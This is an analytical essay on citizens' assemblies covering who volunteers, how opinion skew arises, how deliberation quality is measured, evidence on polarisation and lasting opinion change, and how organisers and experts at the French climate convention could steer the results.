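Bad luck only partly explains why minorities are missing. By 2021 no Irish assembly had included a member of the Traveller community, a traditionally nomadic Irish minority, or an Irish citizen from a visible ethnic minority, according to Suiter and colleagues. The organisers also drew members only from people who could vote in referendums, which ruled out almost all migrants.

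These margins understate the likely error in any real assembly because they account only for chance in the selection. Flanigan and colleagues report that response rates are typically between 2% and 5%, and the few who accept may differ from everyone else in ways that extra seats would not correct. If the public were evenly divided, but 6% of supporters and only 4% of opponents accepted the invitation, supporters would make up 60% of the volunteers and, on average, 60% of a panel drawn from them. Raising the number of seats to 1,000 would cut the margin of error to about 3 points, but the expected share of supporters would still be 60%. Quotas for age or education would help only to the extent that opinions on the question vary with age or education.

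### Who stays away

Graduates accept invitations to citizens' assemblies more often than other people. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, the British climate assembly of 2020, say they sent a fifth of their 30,000 letters to the most deprived postcodes because they expected fewer replies from poor areas. IEMA's *Citizens assemble* reports that more than 1,500 people replied that they were available, which is a little over 5%.

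It is harder to find out why the other 95% did not reply, since people who ignore an invitation are unlikely to answer a survey about it. Practical obstacles are clearly part of the reason. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) summarises a policy brief from an EU-funded project, which recommends help with childcare, transport and digital skills, and warns that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups face several barriers at once.

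Interest in the subject also affects who agrees to take part, which probably skews members' attitudes. Giraudet and colleagues compared members of the French convention with a national survey and found a fairly good match on political leanings and general issues. Members differed mainly in worrying more about the environment and having more confidence in other people. Only 111 to 136 of the 159 members answered the first questionnaire, so the comparison is a little uncertain, but both differences are unsurprising in people who agree to spend many weekends discussing climate change with strangers.

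The difference in trust may be harder to remove. Organisers can set a quota for concern about climate change, but they would probably attract unusually trusting people whatever the subject. Such people may find it easier to agree with one another, and may be more willing to accept sacrifices because they expect everyone else to do their share. The public, which has to live with the recommendations, may be less confident that others will do so.

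In Britain, the skew has also appeared in how members vote. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* finds that a climate assembly in Herefordshire, an English county, had significantly fewer Conservative voters than a representative panel of the county would have had. It finds a similar pattern in recruitment data from three other climate panels. The Herefordshire result comes from a follow-up survey, so part of the gap could reflect which members replied. Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept an invitation to the British assembly on Brexit, according to a case study in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research.

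Together with the shortage of opponents of abortion reform among the Irish members, these cases suggest that people with conservative views are less likely to volunteer. But the evidence comes from only a handful of assemblies, most of them on climate. The French convention on assisted dying doesn't fit the pattern, since support for assisted dying was, if anything, lower among its members than in polls.

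### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy for attitude skew is a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and selected members to match a national poll:

| Concern about climate change | UK population | Members (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 54 (49.1%) |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36 (32.7%) |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 16 (14.5%) |
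| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 3 (2.7%) |
| Other | 0.6% | 1 (0.9%) |

The organisers chose about three more unconcerned people than a proportional share, in case some dropped out. But the extra members were all in the "not very concerned" group. People who were not concerned at all had three seats, while proportional representation would have meant five or six.

Parliament's official evaluators judged that the quota for attitudes to climate change had made the panel more balanced, and they recommended such quotas for citizens' assemblies in general (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, 2021). They also found that more members said they were concerned about climate change when the assembly began than when they had volunteered, perhaps because some had read about it in the meantime. The evaluators therefore advise organisers to reveal as little as possible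 about the topic during recruitment, which would also discourage enthusiasts from volunteering.

This advice is hard to combine with an attitude quota, because organisers have to ask people about a topic to balance opinions on it. They could hide the question among several others, but people may reasonably want to know that an assembly is about a subject like abortion or assisted dying before they commit to it.

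An attitude quota also matches members to the public on only one question. Someone unconcerned about climate change but willing to discuss it for four weekends is probably not typical of unconcerned people. The quota still seems worth having, since without it the panel might have hardly anyone to argue that side.

Payment and practical help are meant to widen the pool and keep members coming. The French climate convention paid €84 a day, or €1,462 in total, plus money for childcare and lost income, and only eight of the 178 people it summoned dropped out. Ireland's assembly on gender equality also paid its members, but organisers had to replace 37 of the 99, and only 38 attended every meeting. The pandemic interrupted that assembly and moved it online, which must account for some of the losses, but earlier Irish assemblies had similar problems. Neither case shows whether money persuaded anyone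 to volunteer, because neither assembly compared paid invitations with unpaid ones.

Suiter and colleagues suspect that the Irish turnover had more to do with home visits. Interviewers called at houses at a set interval until they had filled their quotas. A visit can in theory recruit someone who would have thrown a letter away, but a person who agrees on the doorstep may be less committed than one who replied to an invitation. Interviewers also have difficulty reaching people in apartment blocks, gated communities and remote areas. The researchers suggest that Ireland consider sending letters and then holding a lottery. Home visits also failed to give the abortion assembly a balanced range of opinion.

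Dropouts can unbalance a carefully selected panel. Climate Assembly UK replaced people who withdrew before the first weekend with the closest match it could find among the remaining volunteers. Computer scientists have begun to develop ways to plan for such losses. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to choose substitutes who would keep the panel balanced, while *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) addresses how to choose the original members so that the panel stays representative even after some of them leave.

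### The seven members who were not chosen by lottery

Recruiting members through home visits also depends on the recruiters' honesty. In December 2017 the Irish assembly that had dealt with abortion needed replacements for members who had left. One of RED C's recruiters found seven of them by phone through friends and family instead of knocking on doors, according to RTÉ's *Red C suspends Citizens' Assembly recruiter*. All seven attended only one weekend, in January 2018, when members voted on how Ireland should hold referendums.

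RED C suspended the recruiter and apologised. The assembly's secretariat removed the seven members and had to treat several of that weekend's results as uncertain because the votes had been close.

The Pro Life Campaign, which opposes abortion, called for a full audit of recruitment (Irish Examiner, *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*, 2018). SPUC, a British anti-abortion group, called the assembly an "unrepresentative sham" and said that the affair threw the coming referendum into dispute. The dates don't support that claim, because members had voted on abortion in April 2017, eight months before the recruiter broke the rules. The chair had also stopped replacing members after the February 2017 meeting, so nobody new joined for the last two weekends on abortion (Citizens' Assembly, *Selection of members*).

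The demand for an audit was still reasonable. RED C carried out the audit itself and concluded that the case was isolated, so the public had to rely on the company's own account of its earlier recruitment. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) cite the affair in *Mini-Public Selection* to show why people need to be able to trust that participants were chosen by chance and not through connections. A public draw like the one in Michigan is good evidence that the final lottery was random, but it cannot show that the organisers invited the volunteers at random.

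### Does a lottery give a mandate?

When Climate Assembly UK published its report, Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the academics who had guided the assembly, said it gave "a clear mandate to policy-makers for bold action". Pile's *Climate Assemblies*, a paper for the campaign group Net Zero Watch, calls treating an assembly's findings as a mandate a dangerous mistake. Lafont objects more generally that relying too heavily on assemblies is a shortcut that bypasses the rest of the public.

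The critics are right that an assembly has no mandate, because voters did not choose its members, cannot remove them and never agreed to be bound by their decisions. Closer resemblance to the public would not change this. A large, well-run opinion poll resembles the public better than any assembly does, but that does not entitle its respondents to make law.

But the British assembly only gave advice, which doesn't require a mandate. Expert committees regularly advise governments without resembling the public. This defence is weaker when politicians promise to adopt an assembly's proposals "without filter", as Macron did, because the members then come closer to making the decision.

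An advisory body needs to be what it claims to be, and a citizens' assembly claims to show what ordinary people think once they have studied an issue. That claim is weak if the people most likely to object did not take part, even if the members match the census. Resembling the public is therefore enough for an advisory role, but the members must also resemble it in their opinions, which is where assemblies tend to do worst.

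Some organisers deliberately give certain groups more seats than their share of the population. Scotland's climate assembly did this for young people because they will live with climate change for longer. Respondents to a British survey of about 3,000 people were more likely to trust a climate assembly if the people most affected had a bigger say (Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected*). There is a fair case for the extra seats, but they make the assembly's vote a less reliable guide to what the whole public would conclude.

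Organisers could make any skew much easier to judge by asking members their opinions before the first session and publishing the answers beside a poll with the same wording. Climate Assembly UK came close to this with its table of concern, whereas the organisers of the Irish assembly on gender equality did not know members' views on the subject beforehand. Such figures would let readers estimate how much the skew matters. If a panel of 100 has ten supporters of a proposal in seats that should have gone to firm opponents, an 80–20 vote in favour would have been about 70–30 on a balanced panel, but a 55–45 vote in favour would have been a defeat of about 45–55.

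## How well do members reason, and do they change their minds?

Members of citizens' assemblies usually learn about their subject, and many change their minds. In one large American experiment, however, most of the changes in opinion had faded within ten months. Members' reasoning is harder to assess, because researchers disagree about what good reasoning is and every measure of it is incomplete.

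### Ratings, tests and scored speeches

The simplest way to assess how well members reason is to ask them. Evaluators surveyed the Irish assembly on gender equality every weekend, and Suiter and colleagues report high deliberative quality and good gains in knowledge. *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2022) examined how satisfied members were with their access to the conversation. Less educated members were the most satisfied, and ratings rose over time, particularly among the "pro-life" minority.

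The rise in ratings among members who opposed change is encouraging, because they might be expected to feel pushed aside. But there were so few of them that the rise depends on a handful of answers, and people who expect to be ignored may be content with a short turn to speak. The ratings also measure only whether members felt able to speak, not the quality of the discussion.

Tests of factual knowledge before and after the event show whether members learned, but somebody has to decide which facts matter, and a member can memorise a statistic without getting any better at weighing it.

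The Discourse Quality Index scores what people say in a debate. Steenbergen and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument. Coders divide a debate into speeches, keep only those that contain a demand (a proposal about what should or should not happen), and code each one in several categories.

Take an invented exchange about a motorway speed limit. Anne says that the country should lower the limit, because cars burn less fuel at lower speeds and so emit less carbon dioxide. Paul replies that she is right about the fuel, but that delivery drivers would complete fewer trips a day and so earn less. He suggests lowering the limit only at weekends. A coder would probably score them like this:

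| Category (range of codes) | Anne | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Free to speak without interruption (0–1) | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification (0–3) | 2 | 2 |
| Content of justification | Neutral | Group interest |
| Respect for groups (0–2) | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands (0–2) | Not coded | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments (0–3) | Not coded | 3 |
| Constructive politics (0–2) | 0 | 2 |

Each speaker gives one complete reason, which earns a 2 for justification. A second complete reason would have earned a 3, and a demand with no reason would have earned a 0. Anne isn't scored on respect for other people's demands or arguments because nobody has made any yet. Paul gets top marks for granting her point about fuel and for offering a compromise.

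The index measures whether a speaker connects a reason to a conclusion, not whether the reason is true. Paul would get the same codes even if delivery drivers were on fixed salaries and stood to lose nothing. The index also doesn't measure sincerity, which Steenbergen and colleagues left out deliberately because a coder cannot observe what speakers really want.

Another weakness of the index for citizens' assemblies is that it scores only contributions that contain a demand. Its developers illustrated it on a House of Commons debate, where two of them coded 56 speeches, and members of parliament make demands all the time. Assembly members spend many hours questioning experts, and even an excellent clarifying question gets no score because it contains no demand. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that research has not established threshold values for high and low quality, so a score is mainly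 useful for comparing one debate with another.

### Do people who agree on the reasons agree on the answer?

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses private questionnaires instead of transcripts. Its Deliberative Reason Index measures how well a group's policy preferences fit its opinions about the issue. Each member sorts about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a few policy options. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and another for the options. A correlation of 1 means the two people gave matching answers, and −1 means opposite ones.

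A pair is consistent if the two correlations are equal. The researchers plot each pair on a graph and measure its distance from the diagonal line where the correlations match. This distance is the difference between the correlations divided by √2. Two people with a correlation of 0.8 on the statements but 0.2 on the options are 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42, from the line. They see the issue similarly but want different things done about it, which suggests that at least one of them has not connected their policy preferences to their views on the issue. Two people with correlations of −0.5 and −0.5 are on the line. They disagree about both, but their disagreement over policy makes sense given how differently they see the issue. The index combines the distances for all pairs, and a higher score means shorter distances. Scores near zero are similar to those random answers would produce.

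One of the forums was a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. Its 12 members made 66 possible pairs. Before they met, they agreed fairly well on the statements but not on what to do with the road, and the group scored −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After deliberation, the score rose to 0.49.

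The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. If taking part made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 16 would rise only about 0.2% of the time (somewhat more often in practice, because a few forums belonged to the same study). The average gain was 0.113, on an index that usually runs from 0 to 1. In Uppsala, Sweden, a control group answered the same questionnaires without meeting and did not improve.

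How organisers prepared the group made the biggest difference. The researchers rated this "group building" on a five-level scale. At the third level organisers tell members the rules of discussion, at the fourth members write their own, and at the fifth they are also trained to notice how they think. Each level added about 0.076 to the score, and the benefit was clearest on complex subjects. Forums that lasted more days did not score higher. Members of a 27-day convention may need the time to write proposals, but the finding is little evidence that they reason better than people who meet for a few days.

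The index also has limitations. Nobody checks the statements against the facts, so a group that shares a mistaken belief can score highly. Only 387 of the 722 people in the forums completed the questionnaires, and all the forums took place in Western countries. In one climate forum, committed sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, then walked out when they realised they would not win. The group's score improved after they left. The higher score may accurately reflect how the remaining members reasoned, but it means that a score can rise even when an assembly has failed by driving out its dissenters.

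### Irish citizens and politicians on the same subject

Cognitive complexity, a measure from psychology, captures whether a speaker recognises several sides of an issue (differentiation) and connects them (integration). "Abortion is murder" and "abortion is a right" both score low. Someone who says that the law must protect both the woman's health and the foetus, and explains why the balance might change during pregnancy, scores much higher. In *Argumentative Complexity of Abortion Discourse*, two trained coders used a seven-point scale to rate statements by American campaign groups from 1989 to 1991. "Pro-choice" and "pro-life" groups had similarly low scores.

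Ireland offered an unusual chance to compare citizens with politicians, because its citizens' assembly and a parliamentary committee both discussed abortion in detail in 2016 and 2017 and questioned experts and advocates. In *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues*, Suiter, Farrell and colleagues (2022) compared the cognitive complexity of the two bodies' plenary debates. They expected the assembly's discussion to be deeper, with arguments that considered more sides of the issue, and wider, with more room for other people's views. They found that the citizens had a deeper and more complex grasp of the subject. Politicians and experts tended to adjust how they spoke in the committee, where debate was more strategic and confrontational.

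If experts also changed their manner in the committee, the setting, rather than ability, probably explains much of the gap in reasoning between citizens and politicians. Committee members spoke in front of voters and party colleagues and were about to take a position on a real referendum, while assembly members had no seats to lose. The politicians might well have sounded more thoughtful in the assembly, and the citizens less so in the committee.

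The comparison also covers only the public part of the assembly. Suiter explains that the media and other observers left the room while members talked at their tables. Members had therefore already tried out their questions and arguments on a small group before they spoke in plenary, and the politicians had no equivalent chance. A complex argument is also not necessarily correct. Some moral questions may have simple answers, and a person who gives one would score badly.

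### Do groups move towards extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicts that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they end up with a more extreme version of the opinion they started with. He calls this the law of group polarization and gives two causes. The first is an unbalanced pool of arguments. If eight people who want less immigration discuss it, most of the arguments they hear will support their view, and some will be new to them. The second is social comparison. People who see where the group is heading may move the same way to fit in.

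This is a serious problem for an assembly with a skewed membership. In the Irish abortion assembly, only 8 of 88 members on the third weekend opposed change. If organisers had seated members at random in groups of seven or eight, about half the tables would have had no opponent. Support for change later rose sharply, roughly as Sunstein would predict. But members also heard advocates from both sides in plenary, so the arguments they heard were more balanced than the membership of their tables.

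Researchers in Finland tested the prediction directly in 2012. They surveyed people about immigration, invited those with clearly permissive or restrictive views, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. According to *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, a mixed group had four people from each side. A later analysis, *Talking with like-minded people*, reports 207 participants. Every group had a moderator, discussion rules and balanced information.

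Grönlund and colleagues found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when everyone else in their group shared those attitudes, which is the opposite of what Sunstein's theory predicts. Participants in like-minded and mixed groups also learned about the same amount. Some of the softening may be regression to the mean, because people selected for their strong answers tend to give milder ones the second time. But that would not hide a strong shift toward intolerance.

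The immigration experiment used facilitation in every group, so it cannot show what would have happened without it. In a second Finnish experiment, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland in like-minded groups, some with discussion rules and a facilitator and some with neither. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups with neither, while rules and facilitation reduced or prevented this. Sunstein therefore seems to be right about ordinary conversation among people who agree, but a competently run assembly can avoid the effect.

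A more extreme opinion can also result from good reasoning. Someone who learns that the evidence for their side is stronger than they thought has good grounds for holding their view more firmly. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared participants in the immigration experiment who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two groups did not differ in their social, cognitive or emotional profiles, so there is no evidence that the first group was less thoughtful.

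### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought political opponents together in Dallas, Texas, over a long weekend in September 2019. The 526 registered voters who took part discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned competing experts. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions at home.

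The researchers focused on 26 proposals that deeply divided the two parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. A follow-up paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), reports that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. The control group hardly moved. Participants also came to feel less hostile towards the other party.

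These are the average scores for four of the proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | The two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | Closer |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | Closer |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | Closer |
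| Adopt a Green New Deal (large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy) | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | No significant change |

Some of these shifts were very large for a single weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. But the parties sometimes moved closer without both compromising. Democratic opposition to cutting refugee numbers rose from 58% to 75%, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Democrats moved away from the middle on four of the five divisive immigration proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count such cases as depolarisation because the parties ended up closer together. That definition is reasonable, but a Republican might say that both parties moved left.

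The strongest partisans changed a lot too. Republicans who had scored the refugee proposal at 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. People who start at the end of a scale can only move in one direction, so careless or random answers would also look like moderation. But on immigration, almost all the changes remained significant after the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

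The changes in policy opinions did not last. The researchers combined answers on the 26 proposals into one score from liberal to conservative and measured it again in July 2020. Participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and the long-term effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is fair, but a government that takes a year to respond may be acting on opinions the participants no longer hold.

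A year later, just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement. They think people learned over the weekend to follow politics and to connect their votes with their policy views. But it is odd that the votes differed so much when policy opinions had largely returned to where they were before the event. People who agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have differed from the control group in ways that affected their votes, so it would be rash to credit the whole 24-point difference to three days of discussion.

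### Learning, pressure or new values?

Participants moved in a liberal direction in the Irish abortion assembly, in the Finnish immigration experiment and in four of the five subject areas in Dallas. The evidence from Dallas counts against the suspicion that people were giving the answers they thought the organisers or their neighbours wanted to hear. Participants there answered in confidence and never voted by show of hands, and more than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. A general pressure to sound liberal also would not explain why they moved to the right on the fifth subject, the economy, where Democrats lost enthusiasm for the most ambitious plans to redistribute money.

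The Finnish result is also hard to explain by group pressure, because participants with restrictive views became more tolerant among people who shared those views. They could still have picked up cues from the moderator or the briefing material. Niemeyer and colleagues add that conformity should usually lower their index, since someone who gives in to the group changes their preferred policy without changing their view of the issue. Conforming on both the policy and the view would raise the index, but they found that pairs of members who still disagreed had also become more consistent.

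Other evidence suggests that learning doesn't fully explain why participants change their minds. In earlier deliberative polls, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Most of the change therefore comes from discussion, which can change minds through good arguments, social pressure or both. The return to old opinions after the Dallas event is equally ambiguous. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, or certain opinions may have been easier to hold during the event than afterward.

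Assembly members also face more pressure than participants in deliberative polls, because they have to produce a joint result. In British Columbia, members felt pressure towards the end to join a consensus, since a united assembly would have more influence on the referendum. Secret ballots gave members of the Irish abortion assembly some protection.

Values seem to change less than opinions about particular policies. In the Queensland jury, members already agreed on much of what mattered about the rainforest and the road, and deliberation mostly changed which option they preferred. They seem to have worked out what their existing concerns implied more than they acquired new ones. However, the questionnaire mixed values, such as that nobody should build in World Heritage areas, with factual claims, such as that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, so the results cannot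 cleanly separate the two.

Suiter and Reidy (2020), in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, provide indirect support from the wider Irish public. Voters' choices matched their core values more closely in referendums that followed a deliberative phase, as one would expect if deliberation helps people apply their values. But most people can easily tell which side their values favour on marriage and abortion, which may explain some of the match.

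The way undecided members moved in the Irish assembly fits the same pattern. Someone who values both the life of a foetus and the freedom of a pregnant woman can begin unsure and end up supporting a 12-week limit without giving up either value. When values conflict, as they did between supporters and opponents of assisted dying in France, a substantial minority can attend every session and still disagree at the end. Such members can learn through deliberation exactly what they disagree about, but there is little evidence that it often changes their minds.

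### Who does the talking?

Critics of deliberation have long worried that confident, educated people, especially men, will dominate. There is less evidence on this than the concern deserves, and much of it comes from events other than citizens' assemblies. Niemeyer and colleagues reviewed this evidence and report that most research on deliberative forums has found no effect of education. The main exception is Europolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across Europe. Its least privileged participants, especially less educated people from the edges of the continent, scored lowest on the Discourse Quality Index. They may have reasoned badly, or the index may give higher scores to a style of argument that people learn at university. The participants who gave the most sophisticated justifications listened respectfully to the others and seemed at least as open-minded.

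The same review cites a forum in which women spoke about as much as men and raised about as many topics. It also cites experiments by Karpowitz and Mendelberg, who found that the effect of a group's mix of men and women depends on its decision rule, such as majority or unanimity. Equal numbers of men and women across an assembly therefore do not guarantee equal influence, since individual tables may have an uneven mix.

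Members can notice domination themselves. In surveys of the Irish abortion assembly, they were a little less sure on some weekends that nobody had tried to dominate the discussion. Even a perfect record of speaking time would not establish who dominated, because a member who speaks for two minutes may persuade more people than one who speaks for 20.

Mixed tables give members a better range of arguments, but according to *Talking with like-minded people*, those who are less equipped to face political disagreement can find it easier to take part among people who agree with them. An organiser could let members with similar views prepare together before they meet the other side. The French convention on assisted dying did roughly the reverse, starting with mixed groups and forming opinion groups later, and its minority produced a detailed case.

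Facilitators can correct several of these problems by drawing out quiet members and raising arguments from the briefing papers that nobody at the table has mentioned. The Finnish language experiment suggests that such methods, together with clear rules, can keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme, and the 19 forums suggest that letting members write the rules works even better. But facilitators can also add to the pressure if they push a table towards consensus, as some did in France. They can read out an absent opponent's argument, but they are unlikely to defend it as hard as someone who believes it, or to keep defending it after the first objection.

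## How far can organisers and experts steer the result?

Organisers can steer an assembly most easily by limiting what its members can discuss, hear or vote on separately. Getting members to accept a conclusion they dislike is much harder. At the French climate convention, members defied experts and organisers several times, but had little control over the committee that set the agenda, chose most of the witnesses and designed the ballot.

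Researchers look for signs of influence by organisers and experts at each stage of a single assembly, and for occasions when members resisted it. The most direct test would be to run the same assembly twice with different steering bodies and compare the answers, but no government is likely to pay for that on a national scale.

### From the question to the draft

The first chance to steer an assembly comes when its question is set. When Ireland's parliament set up the assembly on gender equality, it listed six things that the proposals had to do. A senior official told Suiter and colleagues that the previous assembly had been freer to shape its programme because its topic, climate, was more abstract. The organisers added gender-based violence to the list but had little time for anything else. According to *Reflections from the Chair*, Irish politicians also settle the wording without consulting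 the future chair, whom the Taoiseach (the prime minister) nominates. Politicians therefore choose both the subject and the chair, although a secretariat of civil servants organises the sessions.

Organisers must then decide how to divide the subject. The French convention's governance committee created five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production, and assigned members to them at random. All five dealt with energy demand, and members largely did not discuss how France should produce its energy, including the role of nuclear power. Giraudet and colleagues report that the committee considered the nuclear question settled because nuclear power already helps to keep French emissions fairly low. That is a reasonable argument for keeping existing reactors, but it doesn't settle whether France should build more, and no group was assigned that question.

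The same committee invited most of the witnesses. About 130 experts addressed the convention, nearly one for every member. Giraudet and colleagues found that the committee did not always explain its criteria or separate academics from advocates, and that it failed to act on several members' requests for particular speakers. Experts on the same subject usually spoke in turn, without a chance to challenge one another's evidence. The committee considered staging adversarial debates but decided that they did not suit climate change. This makes sense for the basic science, on which a debate would have given sceptics undue prominence, but less so for policy, where well-informed people disagree about what works and who should pay.

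Briefing papers can influence members through what they omit. The convention's technical advisers rated the effect of each block of proposals on emissions, but only on a rough scale from low to high, and members saw the ratings just days before the final vote. Nobody estimated the combined effect, so members approved the package without knowing whether it would meet the 40% target or whether they needed an unpopular measure such as the lower speed limit. The cause was probably a shortage of resources rather than manipulation, since such an assessment usually takes several French officials months of full-time work.

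The facilitators tried to avoid conflict and preferred seeking consensus to holding interim votes. They rarely tested opinion, and when they did, they asked for a show of hands, which may have discouraged dissenters. A few secret interim votes would have shown how divided the members were while they still had time to change the proposals. Giraudet and colleagues also noticed that members received little training in how to deliberate, and that facilitators sometimes let them interrupt one another.

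Experts influence the result most directly at the drafting stage. Giraudet and colleagues saw some of them push too hard for certain measures or dismiss others, and facilitators did not always step in to defend the members' views. Some organisers gave opinions too. One of the committee's co-chairs spoke to members as an expert, and other committee members and a guarantor (one of those monitoring the convention's impartiality) told members what they thought of particular measures.

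Members of the housing group received a 34-page text from the technical advisers that included bans, fines and penalties they had not discussed. They complained, and the advisers corrected the text later that weekend. The members did not object to all compulsion, but they were more comfortable imposing it on institutions than on individuals, and wanted the state to try incentives first.

### Voting in blocks

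The members voted on 150 proposals in 44 blocks of between one and 13. They learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many wanted to vote on each proposal separately. Giraudet and colleagues believe that the blocks helped produce the high approval figures, because a member could not reject one proposal without rejecting the rest of its block.

Suppose 100 members vote on a block of three measures, and each member supports the block if they like at least two of the measures.

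| Members | Cycle lanes | More trains | Ban on old cars | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | For | For | For | For |
| 50 | For | For | Against | For |
| 15 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Total in favour | 85 | 85 | 35 | 85 |

Whoever groups the measures into blocks can change which ones pass, even if no member's views change. In separate votes, the cycle lanes and trains pass easily and the ban on old cars fails. In a single vote all three pass, and the ban appears to have 85% support when only 35% of members wanted it. But if the 50 members in the second row cared most about stopping the ban, the block would lose by 65 votes to 35, and the two popular measures would fail too.

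The French results look more like the first case. Support was by far the lowest for the shorter working week and the motorway speed limit, which members could vote on more or less directly. But these were also the two most sensitive proposals, and they might have done badly under any voting system.

Trust among the members may also explain the high figures. A typical member had helped to write only about a fifth of the proposals, and those who answered a survey rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10. Of the 78 schemes for financing the measures, 75 also won a majority, which suggests that most of the proposals would have passed if members had voted on them one by one. Voting in blocks probably changed few outcomes, but it made the convention look more united than it was.

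Irish members have had more say over their ballots. At the assembly on gender equality, they agreed more than 35 amendments to the ballot paper during the final weekend, and professional returning officers oversaw the vote. Organisers still have influence because they write the first version, but members can ask to split a question that combines two issues.

### The carbon tax

The convention's best-known act of defiance concerned the carbon tax. Most experts who spoke about the tax favoured it, and the governance committee planned a special group to work on it. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey (53%) supported an increase. Support was still high at the start of the second session, provided the government spent the revenue on reducing emissions.

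Then, while economists were presenting the arguments for and against the tax, a few members angrily interrupted to say that they had not come to make up for the government's failures on the issue. One of them pointed to a question in the researchers' questionnaire as proof that somebody wanted the convention to endorse the tax. Giraudet and colleagues had not tested the questionnaire beforehand. They later accepted that a few of its questions could seem biased, and reworded them.

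The convention never discussed the subject again. In the final session, 57% of the 105 members who voted wanted a five-year moratorium before anyone discussed an increase, and 28% were against. Members accepted the principle of a carbon tax only at the European level.

The episode is strong evidence that the organisers could not get whatever conclusion they wanted, but much weaker evidence that the members deliberated well. A protest by a few members ended discussion of a tax that about half of the convention had initially supported, so a small, determined group can evidently narrow an agenda as effectively as a committee can. Some supporters of the tax may have changed their minds, while others may have decided that it wasn't worth a fight. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because the first survey and the final vote used different questions and had different numbers of participants.

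Members also resisted on procedure. Prominent figures on the governance committee and among the guarantors encouraged them to ask for referendums, but 60% to 80% of members voted against requesting them for their technical proposals. When the members invited President Macron, he offered them dinner at his official residence. They asked him to sit at a table with them in a working session instead. The committee was appalled, but he agreed.

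### Were the members captured?

Capture happens when an interest group or a set of experts gets a public body to serve its own aims. The fullest defence of the French members against this charge rests on a distinction between blind and rational deference. People defer blindly when they accept a claim only because an expert makes it, and rationally when they have good reasons to trust the expert, such as relevant qualifications, and remain ready to challenge what they hear. On this view, experts' influence amounts to capture only if they exploit people's ignorance or abuse their own authority to advance an agenda. MPs also depend on civil servants and lobbyists for technical detail, and most people still regard the resulting laws as the MPs' own.

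Much of what happened at the convention fits this account. The housing group adopted the experts' idea of compulsory renovation fairly quickly, but the case for it was strong, and members added subsidies that would make the work free for people who could not afford it. When the head of the Paris airports gave a long talk on the history of the climate, a member asked him to explain how to reduce short flights. A senior legal official left private contracts off a list of legal instruments. A member asked why, and the official conceded that the convention could make proposals about contracts too.

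The members' own answers are more mixed. In the final session, 92% of the 65 who replied to a survey named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions, and 74% named the technical advisers. When asked who had proposed measures that members had not already thought of, 27 of 63 named the outside experts and seven named the governance committee. Giraudet and colleagues describe this as a limited role for the experts, although more than four in ten respondents named them. Most members did not answer these surveys, and those who did may have been happier with the process than the rest.

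The defence is convincing for the witnesses and advisers, whom members could question and correct, but much less so for the governance committee, as the observers who make this argument largely acknowledge. (Some of these observers also belonged to Giraudet's research team, so the two broadly favourable accounts are not independent.) The committee's 15 members decided who would speak, what each session would cover and how the voting would work. Researchers could not attend its meetings. The organisers drew two convention members by lot to sit on the committee, replacing them after each session, but outsiders do not know how much influence these members had.

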